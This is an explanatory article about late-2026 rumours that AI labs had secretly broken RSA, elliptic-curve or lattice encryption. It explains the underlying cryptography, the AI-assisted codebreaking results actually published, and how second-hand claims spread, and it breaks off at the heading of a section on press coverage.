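# The November 2026 rumours that AI had secretly broken encryption

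## How internet encryption works and what it means to break it

In the second half of November 2026, claims spread online that an artificial-intelligence company had secretly broken the encryption that protects banking, messaging and Bitcoin. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four mathematical papers. One of them proves a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, but the attack needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built. On 5 December Anthropic and its rival OpenAI said that each had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the details. How true the rumours were depends on which encryption is meant and what counts as breaking it.

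Computers encrypt data with two kinds of methods. In a shared-key method such as AES, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. This is fast and strong, but *Post-Quantum Cryptography, Explained* (Cintas, 2026) notes that two strangers both need the key before they begin, and anyone might copy it on the way. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each party a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. A browser and a bank use public-key methods to agree on a fresh shared key, then use AES with that key to encrypt the data they exchange. Anyone who breaks the public-key step learns the shared key and can read everything that follows.

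Public-key methods also provide digital signatures. The owner of a private key signs a document or a payment with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Browsers use these signatures to check that they have reached a bank's real site and not an impostor's.

### RSA and the difficulty of factoring

The best-known public-key method is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in 1977. In a toy version, the owner multiplies the primes 61 and 53 to get the modulus, 3233, and publishes it with a public exponent, 17. To send the number 65, a stranger raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and keeps only the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power of a private exponent, 2753, divides by 3233 again and gets the remainder 65, the original number.

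To get the private exponent from the primes, the owner subtracts one from each and multiplies the results, 60 × 52 = 3120, then finds the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. That number is 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. This step is quick for anyone who knows 3120, but calculating 3120 requires the primes. An eavesdropper sees only 3233 and 17, but one who can factor 3233 can easily work out the private exponent and read every message encrypted with that key. Factoring is trivial here, because dividing 3233 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches 53 on the sixteenth try.

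RSA-2048, the widely used size, has a modulus of 617 decimal digits, the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. Finding them by dividing by one prime after another would take impossibly long. The general number field sieve is much faster, and public records show how large a number it can factor. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a number from a challenge list that the company RSA Security began in 1991. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone can check such an answer with a single division, however hard it was to find. The previous record, from 2020, took several months and tens of thousands of computers.

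Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, broke Lu's record later the same month, publishing the two factors of an 896-bit number on 19 September. Anthropic's model Claude helped find them by adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The unofficial tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) accordingly classes the year's records as faster engineering, and estimates that RSA-2048 is roughly 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. At that ratio, factoring RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million processors.

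This figure is extrapolated from a formula and assumes that the attacker uses publicly known methods. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People trust RSA because able people have looked for a fast method for nearly fifty years and have not published one. The figure therefore rules out a break by brute computing power, but not by a secret new algorithm, which is what the November rumours alleged. Smaller algorithmic improvements still appear. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that, in the same month, AI agents working with cryptographers found ways to use fewer resources to forge signatures under old 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

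### Elliptic curves, quantum computers and recorded traffic

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. Points on a suitable curve can be added together by a set rule, and a computer can quickly add a fixed starting point to itself k times, even when k has 78 digits. The private key is k, and the public key is the resulting point. Working back from the public key to k is so slow with the best publicly known methods that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives about as much protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key. The small keys made the method popular. Most web connections use it to agree on a shared key, and Bitcoin uses it for signatures. An owner spends bitcoins by signing a transfer, so anyone who could compute k from a public key could sign in the owner's place.

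In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold blends of 0 and 1, and for a few special problems it can find a repeating pattern that an ordinary computer would have to search for step by step. Factoring is one of these problems. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. A similar calculation gives the factors of any RSA modulus from a period, though it may take more than one try to choose a starting number that works. No ordinary computer can find the period for a 617-digit modulus, but Shor's algorithm can, and a variant of it recovers k on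 an elliptic curve.

There is still disagreement about how near such a machine is. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone will ever build one, notes in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer, and that a 2026 claim to have factored 21 depended on a circuit whose designers already knew the answer. Others look at how large a machine an attack would need, and those estimates have fallen. F5, a network-security company, gives estimates of a billion qubits in 2012, 20 million in 2019 and one million in May 2025. In April 2026 Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, cited a figure of only 10,000 qubits for P-256, a common elliptic curve. Both sides can be right, because Recht is describing what quantum computers have done so far, while the estimates are for a machine not yet built. The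 falling estimates were enough to move the US government to act. An executive order of 22 June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures a year later.

The deadline for key agreement comes first because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The recording includes the public values from which the two computers derived their shared key, and anyone who later learns to solve the underlying problem can recover that key and read the conversation. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) recommends acting at once for data that will still have value in three to ten years, such as bank, health or government records. Signatures are less urgent because a forger in 2035 cannot impersonate a bank in a conversation that ended in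 2026. The same reasoning applies whether a future break comes from a quantum computer or from new mathematics on an ordinary one.

### The lattice standards

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its main US standards date from August 2024, when NIST, the US standards agency, introduced ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures (*Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards*, 2024). ML-KEM is derived from an earlier design, CRYSTALS-Kyber (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, *ML-KEM Evaluation Report*, 2026).

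Behind both standards stands a problem with the name "learning with errors". Suppose the secret is the pair x = 3, y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders on division by 17. The owner publishes equations that are slightly wrong on purpose:

- 2x + 7y ≈ 8
- 11x + 4y ≈ 1
- 5x + 9y ≈ 9

The true values on the right are 7, 2 and 9. Solving the first two equations as written with school algebra gives x = 9, y = 1, which is far from the secret and fails the third equation badly, because the algebra magnifies the two small errors. With two unknowns, an attacker can test all 289 possible pairs against a longer list of equations. But ML-KEM has 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns, depending on the version, and takes remainders on division by 3329.

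Substituting every possible set of values for the unknowns into the left-hand sides of the equations produces a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The published right-hand sides mark a spot slightly off one of these points, and finding the secret means finding that point. In two dimensions, a person can spot it at a glance. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows a method that would find it in a practical amount of time. Here too, confidence in the encryption rests on judgement rather than proof. Alagic, Dang and Moody write in NIST's summary of the standard that ML-KEM is "believed to be secure" against an adversary with a quantum computer.

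Plain learning with errors takes a lot of space, because a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns need a million coefficients. In the ring version, each row of coefficients is a shifted copy of the row above, with a change of sign where the row wraps around, so a thousand numbers determine the whole table. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on the module version, which builds the table from a few such blocks and so has somewhat less symmetry. In ML-KEM, each block covers 256 unknowns, and the table is two, three or four blocks on each side.

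The structure makes keys smaller. ML-KEM's public keys take 800, 1,184 or 1,568 bytes according to Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry*, while those of FrodoKEM, a rival scheme built on unstructured lattices, take about 9,600 bytes at its lowest setting. But an attacker may also be able to exploit the symmetry that saves this space. Cryptographers had worried about this for years before Anthropic published its quantum attack on structured lattices.

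Browser makers usually pair the newer mathematics with an older method, in case the newer one fails. In this hybrid arrangement, the two computers run both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange named X25519, then mix the results into one shared key. An eavesdropper has to defeat both methods to recover it. In 2019 Cloudflare and Google tested hybrids with two other candidate methods, one of them SIKE. Three years later, as Red Sift recalls, researchers broke SIKE using an ordinary computer. Connections that had paired SIKE with an elliptic curve were still protected by the curve.

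According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare at the end of September 2026 used hybrid key agreement. Only about 15% of the servers that hold its customers' websites supported it. A page can therefore travel under the hybrid method between the browser and Cloudflare, but under an older one between Cloudflare and the website's server. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of visits affected, because the first counts requests and the second counts servers, whether busy or idle.

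Neither figure covers signatures. ML-DSA signatures are larger than the older kinds, and replacing signatures requires browsers, servers and the authorities that issue website certificates to change together. Cloudflare had only reached early pilots by June. If someone broke ML-KEM, hybrid traffic would still have the elliptic-curve protection it had before. If someone broke elliptic curves instead, ML-KEM would still hide the contents of hybrid traffic from an eavesdropper, but an attacker able to forge the older signatures could impersonate websites.

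### Faster in theory, broken in practice

A theoretical attack is a method that provably beats earlier ones as problems grow, whether or not anyone could run it. A practical break defeats a deployed system at its real key size with resources that someone has or could obtain. A practical attack broke SIKE's underlying method while SIKE was still a candidate for standardisation. The internet still uses RSA, although Shor's algorithm has been a theoretical attack on it for 32 years.

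The gap between the two can be enormous, because theorists measure how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input and often ignore constant factors, however large. Imagine a cipher with an n-bit key that can be broken by a search of 2ⁿ steps, and a new attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n² steps. The new attack's step count grows far more slowly, so it is faster for every key longer than about 1,020 bits. At that length, either method would take far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists use the term "galactic algorithm" for a method that is faster only on inputs so large that it is never worth running.

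Theorists also classify algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows with n. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any fixed power. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as n raised to the power log n, falls in between. At n = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, the quasi-polynomial formula gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the exponential one gives 2¹⁰²⁴. A drop from exponential to quasi-polynomial is a startling result in theory, but the formula leaves out the constants that determine whether anyone can use the algorithm.

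The way cryptographers use the word "broken" adds to the confusion. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they have an "infamously low bar" for calling a standard broken. If designers promise that an attack will take 2¹²⁸ steps and somebody finds one that takes 2¹²⁰, many specialists will call the standard broken, although nobody can perform 2¹²⁰ steps. This is sensible because small weaknesses often grow into larger ones and replacing a standard takes many years. But a bank customer who hears "broken" will think that someone can empty their account.

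### What P versus NP would settle

According to one of the November rumours, an AI company had proved P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP because checking a proposed factor takes one division. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every problem in NP, including factoring, the elliptic-curve problem and learning with errors.

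A proof that P = NP would be a disaster for the theory of cryptography, but it might not let anyone read a single encrypted message. A polynomial-time algorithm could still take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 2¹¹⁰⁰ steps for a 2,048-bit modulus. The proof also might not supply a usable method. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs in rotation and checks their output. If P = NP, this procedure already factors numbers in polynomial time, but its astronomical fixed overhead makes it useless in practice. To read anyone's mail, an attacker would need an algorithm that is fast at real key sizes, and could use it without a proof that P = NP.

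Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, a blog post written as a phone call from a financial newsletter, explains that P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography based on hard problems but not sufficient. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution, and factoring is probably not among them. It would also guarantee only that those problems are hard in the worst case, whereas cryptographers need nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to crack. RSA might also be breakable even if factoring is hard, since nobody has proved that reading an RSA message requires factoring the modulus.

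Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities in 1995 into five imaginary worlds:

| World | What holds there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or near enough; almost no cryptography survives |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but hard cases are rare and difficult to find |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but nobody can build ciphers from them |
| Minicrypt | Shared-key encryption and signatures work; public-key encryption does not |
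| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption works |

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out most of Algorithmica but none of the other four worlds. In November 2026, a research version of Claude took a step towards such a proof by proving that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The caller in Aaronson's post confuses VNP with VPN, the privacy software, and asks whether the result breaks cryptography. If anything, the result might help someone eventually prove a cipher secure. That would require showing that the real world is Cryptomania, and even then the theorem would establish only that some secure public-key method exists, which need not be RSA.

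## Second-hand claims on social media and why many believed them

Alex Thorn, head of research at the digital-asset firm Galaxy, compiled a timeline of the November rumours from posts on X. It starts on 15 November with a claim that an AI lab had broken ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method used in Bitcoin. By 24 November people were sharing a claim about P = NP. Elon Musk joined in the following weekend.

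| Date | Claim | Source given | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | A lab has broken ECDSA | None named | Bitcoin and website signatures |
| 20 November | Anthropic has an attack on ring-LWE | None named | Lattice-based encryption |
| 21 November | Lab insiders hint at fast factoring | A friend of the writer | RSA |
| 22 November | "The end to privacy" | None named | Unspecified |
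| 24 November | P = NP | None named | In principle, all public-key methods |
| 28–29 November | A lab has cracked RSA-2048 | "A few people", according to Musk | RSA |

The speculation is older than Thorn's list. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argued on 9 September that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI had begun to solve problems that had resisted people for decades. On 22 October, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, repeated a point from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the 376 mathematical papers OpenAI had just listed. Aaronson's post also mentioned sources who suggested that the big labs were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a tracker that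 opened on 28 November, also dates the rumour to October. Many people were therefore already expecting a leak before the first post on Thorn's list.

### From elliptic curves to P = NP

The ECDSA claim would have been easy to support with a forged signature, which anyone could have checked quickly. Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, also published elliptic-curve puzzles in 1997 so that people could demonstrate progress without harming anyone. Nobody supported the claim with a forged signature or a solved puzzle.

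The claim about ring-LWE (the ring version of learning with errors) came closest to what later emerged. The News International's *Elon Musk weighs in on rumors of AI lab breaking RSA-2048 encryption* (2026) cites an X post about the Lattice Frontier Workshop, an invitation-only event at MIT on 17 November where Anthropic had reportedly presented a major theoretical result. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), MIT Technology Review later reported that the MIT professor Vinod Vaikuntanathan hosted a closed-door meeting in November where researchers discussed work that Anthropic had shared.

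The rumour about lattices appeared three days after a private meeting on the same subject, so it looks like a leak, though nobody has publicly traced it to anyone who attended. Ten days after the post, Anthropic published its quantum attack on structured lattices, the family that includes ring-LWE. The MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said that the attack would not threaten today's encryption, as Constantin reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (2026). The rumour was right about the company and the subject. But an "attack" can be anything from a theorem to a working tool, and most people wanted to know which this was.

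The post of 21 November reached 2.6 million views. Its writer repeated a friend's account of hints from people inside AI labs that factoring had become fast. The claim had therefore passed through at least three people (an insider, the friend and the writer) before it reached readers.

The factoring story may have an innocent origin. On 26 November BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) named six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, pointed out that the papers contain no faster way to factor. They prove how long the existing method, the number field sieve, takes, without the unproven assumptions behind earlier estimates. Someone who heard about "a breakthrough on the complexity of factoring" could easily have repeated it as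 "a breakthrough in factoring", though whether anyone did is a guess.

The phrase from 22 November, "the end to privacy", does not specify a cryptosystem, so nobody could have tested it. Almost any weakness that came out later would have seemed to confirm it.

The P = NP claim of 24 November drew 2.9 million views. AI labs were by then publishing their major theorems with Lean files, which let a computer check every step of a proof, so people who believed the claim could reasonably have asked for one, but none appeared. Also on 24 November, someone posted about the RSA rumours on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The rumours themselves had become a topic of discussion, and from then on a person could hear about them several times a day without encountering anyone who knew whether they were true.

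Musk replied to Franz Bruckhoff, an AI engineer who had written that an unnamed frontier lab had cracked RSA-2048. Musk wrote, "I've heard this from a few people," and gave no details. He founded the AI company xAI, so he is better placed than most people to hear gossip from rival labs. But the people he heard it from might have had inside knowledge, or they might have read the post with 2.6 million views. By Monday, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) had a headline saying that Germany's cybersecurity agency "warns" that RSA may have been cracked, although the agency had said only that it was reviewing the claim.

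People who acted on the rumours could also have received contradictory advice. On 29 November, Lemmer-Webber (2026), a co-author of the protocol behind the social network Mastodon, posted on Mastodon about hearing "through various channels" that a factoring breakthrough might be out soon. Lemmer-Webber stressed that these were rumours and recommended moving from RSA to elliptic curves, which would be "a good idea anyway". But two weeks earlier, the first post on Thorn's list had claimed that elliptic-curve signatures were broken.

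### What a poster could have shown

RSA Security's old challenge list includes a 2,048-bit number, and anyone who had factored it could have settled the argument over RSA-2048 by publishing one factor. Each factor has about 309 digits, so it would have fit in two standard 280-character posts on X. Publishing it would not have revealed the method. When Eric Lu posted a factor of RSA-260 in September, people could check it even though, as Scientific American noted, he had offered very few details about how he found it.

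Cryptographers already had a test for such claims. In November 2023, members of a post-quantum mailing list were discussing a scientist's claim to have broken RSA-2048 without cryogenics or special materials. The Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell advised ignoring any such announcement unless it included the factors of a challenge number or a signature that only someone who knew the factors could produce. Otherwise, readers should "press delete, and move on" (Maxwell, 2023, *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?*). None of the factoring posts of November 2026 meets this test.

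The lack of published factors is a good reason to disbelieve somebody who claims to have personally broken RSA, but only weak evidence that no lab had done so. A person who heard about a break from a friend has no factors to post, and a lab that wants to keep a break secret will not publish any. Nobody could have demonstrated the lattice attack on a real key either, because it needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Only the proof could have supported the ring-LWE rumour, and the proof was still private on 20 November.

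America 2.0's editors rated the evidence for a break as "low". They listed six kinds of evidence that would change their assessment: a published algorithm, a repeatable demonstration, an attack on RSA as people actually use it, a verified proof that P = NP, a lab's confirmation and an official warning. As of 29 November, they had seen none of these.

The third item on that list has precedents, since RSA keys have failed before without any advance in factoring. In 2012 researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017 a flaw in Infineon security chips was found to make some 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. An AI system that found another such flaw could break many real keys without breaking the mathematics of RSA, and someone repeating the news second-hand might well say "AI has broken RSA".

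### A month of famous proofs

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts being asked at a dinner on 19 November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, and the next morning he woke up to news of the proof. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained it with Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. After that, saying that AI couldn't yet do something was a weak argument against a rumour that it had.

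The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers and RSA depends on them, so many readers assumed a connection. The hypothesis describes how many primes there are below a given number. Below one million there are 78,498, and a standard smooth formula gives about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get as the numbers grow. This does not help anyone find which two primes someone multiplied to make a particular 617-digit modulus. Even if the hypothesis did lead to a fast factoring method, nobody would have needed to wait for the proof, because a programmer could have assumed that the hypothesis was true, run the method and checked the factors by multiplying them.

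Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result using two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but the proofs show that no polynomial-length sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Anthropic proved that the sequence must have at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps for an n × n table, up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

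This is a proof that something is hard, so it points away from P = NP, and Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. The claim that P = NP went viral the next day anyway. Another recent result gave it slightly more support. OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve, and Aaronson had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% in response. But MIT researchers quoted in America 2.0 say the new algorithms are only "slightly subexponential". The algorithms are also for logic puzzles, and nobody has turned them into a way to factor numbers.

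Another of the month's AI results concerned the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Factoring programs process an enormous table near the end of a run, but nearly all its entries are zero, and a lower exponent would not speed up the special methods the programs use for such tables.

The subject of the rumours followed the news quite closely. The factoring post appeared the day after news of a famous theorem about primes, and the P = NP post appeared the day after news of a famous theorem about its algebraic analogue. On 20 November Aaronson had also called P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis had been resolved. This is the pattern one would expect if people were guessing what AI would solve next and others were repeating the guesses as news. It could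 also be coincidence, and a lab might have had several secrets that leaked in that order.

Some observers also found the labs' silence suspicious. The News International quotes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who wondered why nobody was talking about the problem behind electronic secrets when so many others were being solved, and thought "maybe they've already solved it". A lab with nothing to report would also be silent, but the suspicion deserves some weight because Anthropic had kept a codebreaking result private earlier in the year while it warned the people affected.

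### What AI had already broken

That result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate to become a US post-quantum standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a known lattice in disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain extra symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker make progress, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000. One copy of the model had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

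For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working signing keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server, and that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK in a different way. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and no deployed system used HAWK. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would have removed much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it, as Birch notes.

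Outside experts disagreed about how impressive this was. In Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*, Thomas Espitau, who has published research on HAWK, called it one of the most significant codebreaking results of the year. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, replied that the model had competently assembled existing tools, and that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a post-quantum candidate. If Faux is right, the HAWK result is weaker evidence about RSA than it might seem, because many more people have attacked RSA over nearly fifty years.

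Anthropic's second July result was harder to dismiss in this way because its target was AES, one of the world's most heavily studied ciphers. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made the best known attack on a seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster, but this did not affect full AES. The seven-round attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

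The same model produced several smaller results of this kind, such as recovering keys from 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. None of these results affected RSA or elliptic curves.

In September, Steve Weis, an Anthropic researcher who had also co-written the HAWK study, factored the 270-digit number RSA-896 with Claude's help. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) lists this among the results that lent the rumours credibility, although the factorisation involved no new algorithm. A casual reader could mistake a headline such as "Anthropic's AI breaks RSA record" for a claim that the AI had broken RSA itself.

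Then on 9 November, six days before the first post on Thorn's list, Kovacs reported two Google DeepMind attacks on 1,024-bit RSA that need less computation than earlier ones. These did involve new ideas, and some old systems still use such keys, but the savings were modest. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian report on the work, Antipov (2026) says that they reduced the computation by a factor of 3.5 and that one forged signature takes four billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, that would be 46 days of continuous traffic.

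By mid-November, AI's published codebreaking results were one real break of a candidate scheme that was not in use, attacks on deliberately weakened ciphers, a factoring record achieved through better engineering, and some reductions in the work needed to break obsolete keys. These were strong results for a technology that, by Anthropic's account, could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. But none came near a practical break of RSA-2048 or the elliptic curves that protect Bitcoin.

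### What repeated hearsay is worth

Musk had heard the claim from "a few people", Lemmer-Webber through "various channels", and Aaronson, in a post of 25 November, from "multiple reliable sources". How much weight these reports deserve depends on whether their sources had learned of the claim separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the rumours there was a one in a thousand chance that a secret break of RSA-2048 existed, and that a report of one is five times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. A single report raises the chance to about 0.5%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 125 and raise it to about 11%. If all three people heard the story from the same person, the chance stays at about 0.5%.

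Nobody has shown that the November reports were independent, and several common sources are possible. BigGo Finance pointed to the Google papers. Newsroom America's summary starts with the MIT meeting, but that took place two days after the ECDSA post and concerned lattices. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk misread Aaronson's post of 25 November. This may well explain the talk on the last weekend of the month, but the posts on Thorn's list had all appeared by the 24th. Aaronson's October remarks about labs testing their models on cryptography could have influenced those earlier posts, though no one has documented a link.

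The posts also differed about which system had been broken. A report that ECDSA was broken does not corroborate a report that RSA was broken, since the two rest on different problems and a new attack on one need not work on the other. Together, the reports support at most the vaguer claim that some lab had found something to do with cryptography. With so many people guessing about so many systems, somebody was likely to be roughly right. The ring-LWE post looks better than a lucky guess because it named the company as well as the problem, and because the information could plausibly have leaked from a private meeting. It is still only one success out of several attempts, and a reader on 20 November could not have known which post to trust.

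A leaked claim can also be sincere but wrong. Claude took a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become convinced it worked. During that month, an employee could truthfully have told a friend that Claude had reported finding a better attack on AES. The friend could not have found out whether the attack worked, because the researchers didn't know yet. When repeating the claim, the friend might also easily have left out that the attack was on a seven-round version.

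AI's track record was a better guide than the posts to whether the labs had unpublished codebreaking results. Anthropic had broken HAWK in July and said then that it was auditing other schemes, so it probably had more results by November. It had also asked in July how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences. Someone who predicted in mid-November that the labs held unpublished results would have been right, as the announcement of 5 December confirmed. But the track record gave no reason to think that RSA-2048 in particular had been broken, and the December announcement did not name any algorithm.

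## Scott Aaronson's statements and the Guardian report

Scott Aaronson gave the rumours their most credible support. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who specialises in the theory of quantum computing and has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized for 21 years. He also used to work for OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) notes. He was therefore more likely than most people to hear about unpublished results and better able to judge them. Unlike most people posting on X, he explained how sure he was of what he had heard, so his statements can be checked one by one against what came out later.

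### What Aaronson wrote

Aaronson first addressed the cryptography rumours in his blog's comments on the night of 24 November, after posting about the VP and VNP proofs that day. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) later summarised what he had been telling readers who asked. He had "heard meowing from the bag" and was almost certain that it held a cat. He had also heard many rumours that it held venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he could neither dismiss these rumours nor say how much to believe them.

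Aaronson became part of the story early the next afternoon, when he published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The post is mostly about mathematics. OpenAI had just proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4, settling a question from the late 1960s, and Aaronson compared the moment to Galileo first pointing a telescope at the stars. Near the end, after celebrating a run of proofs that certain problems are hard, he predicted that AI would also find shocking new algorithms, some of which "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Because people had been "hounding" him about it, he added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area".

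Aaronson immediately added that until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab, he would be "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were. He did not want to spread unverified rumours, and he worried that people had garbled the exact claims as they passed them on. He told readers whose main concern was their Bitcoin wallet to look elsewhere for rumours about ECDSA.

If he was still waiting to hear directly from someone at a lab, his reliable sources were repeating what others had told them. He had not seen a proof or a program. He was certain because several people he trusted agreed that something existed, but he did not say whether they had learned of it independently.

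Read with the qualification, the passage supports only the claim that the labs had made some major advance in codebreaking. Someone who doesn't know what a result is can't know that it breaks a deployed system. The wording was unfortunate, because "that area" comes just after the prediction about deployed cryptosystems, and a reader could easily conclude that the labs had already broken one.

That evening, BigGo Finance attributed a much more specific claim to Aaronson, reporting that his post had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. The post does not mention factoring. BigGo also credited him with saying that a factoring method would not necessarily endanger Bitcoin signatures, which is not in the post either. He may have discussed both points in the comments, where readers were asking about particular rumours,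 and BigGo may have merged his answers with the post. The report made a rumour that had begun with a friend of a friend on X seem to come from a well-known professor.

On Friday 27 November, Aaronson was much more precise in *Every call*, a mock phone call. When the caller asks whether the labs have broken RSA, he says he has "specific information" that the labs will soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of codebreaking, and that it "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He says he can't say more on the record. He has also heard a great many rumours about other results, some of which would put people at risk straight away if true, but he has no specific information about those.

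Within two days, Aaronson had gone from not knowing what the result was to knowing roughly what it was and how much it mattered. He did not say who had told him, but he later mentioned that many cryptographers had received briefings on it, so he may have spoken to one of them.

He gave two reasons for taking the more alarming rumours seriously. Many earlier rumours about the labs' mathematical breakthroughs had turned out to be correct, and it would be "astonishing good luck" if every current protocol survived AI systems that could now outdo human mathematicians. These are good reasons to expect a serious break eventually, but they don't support one rumour over another, because they apply equally to RSA, elliptic curves and any other system.

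He also had good grounds for thinking that the labs held results back. According to BigGo Finance, OpenAI dated its proof about VP and VNP to 6 November but released it only on the 23rd, hours after Anthropic had published its own. OpenAI could presumably keep a dangerous result secret for longer than the 17 days it apparently held back this harmless one.

### How the press reported it

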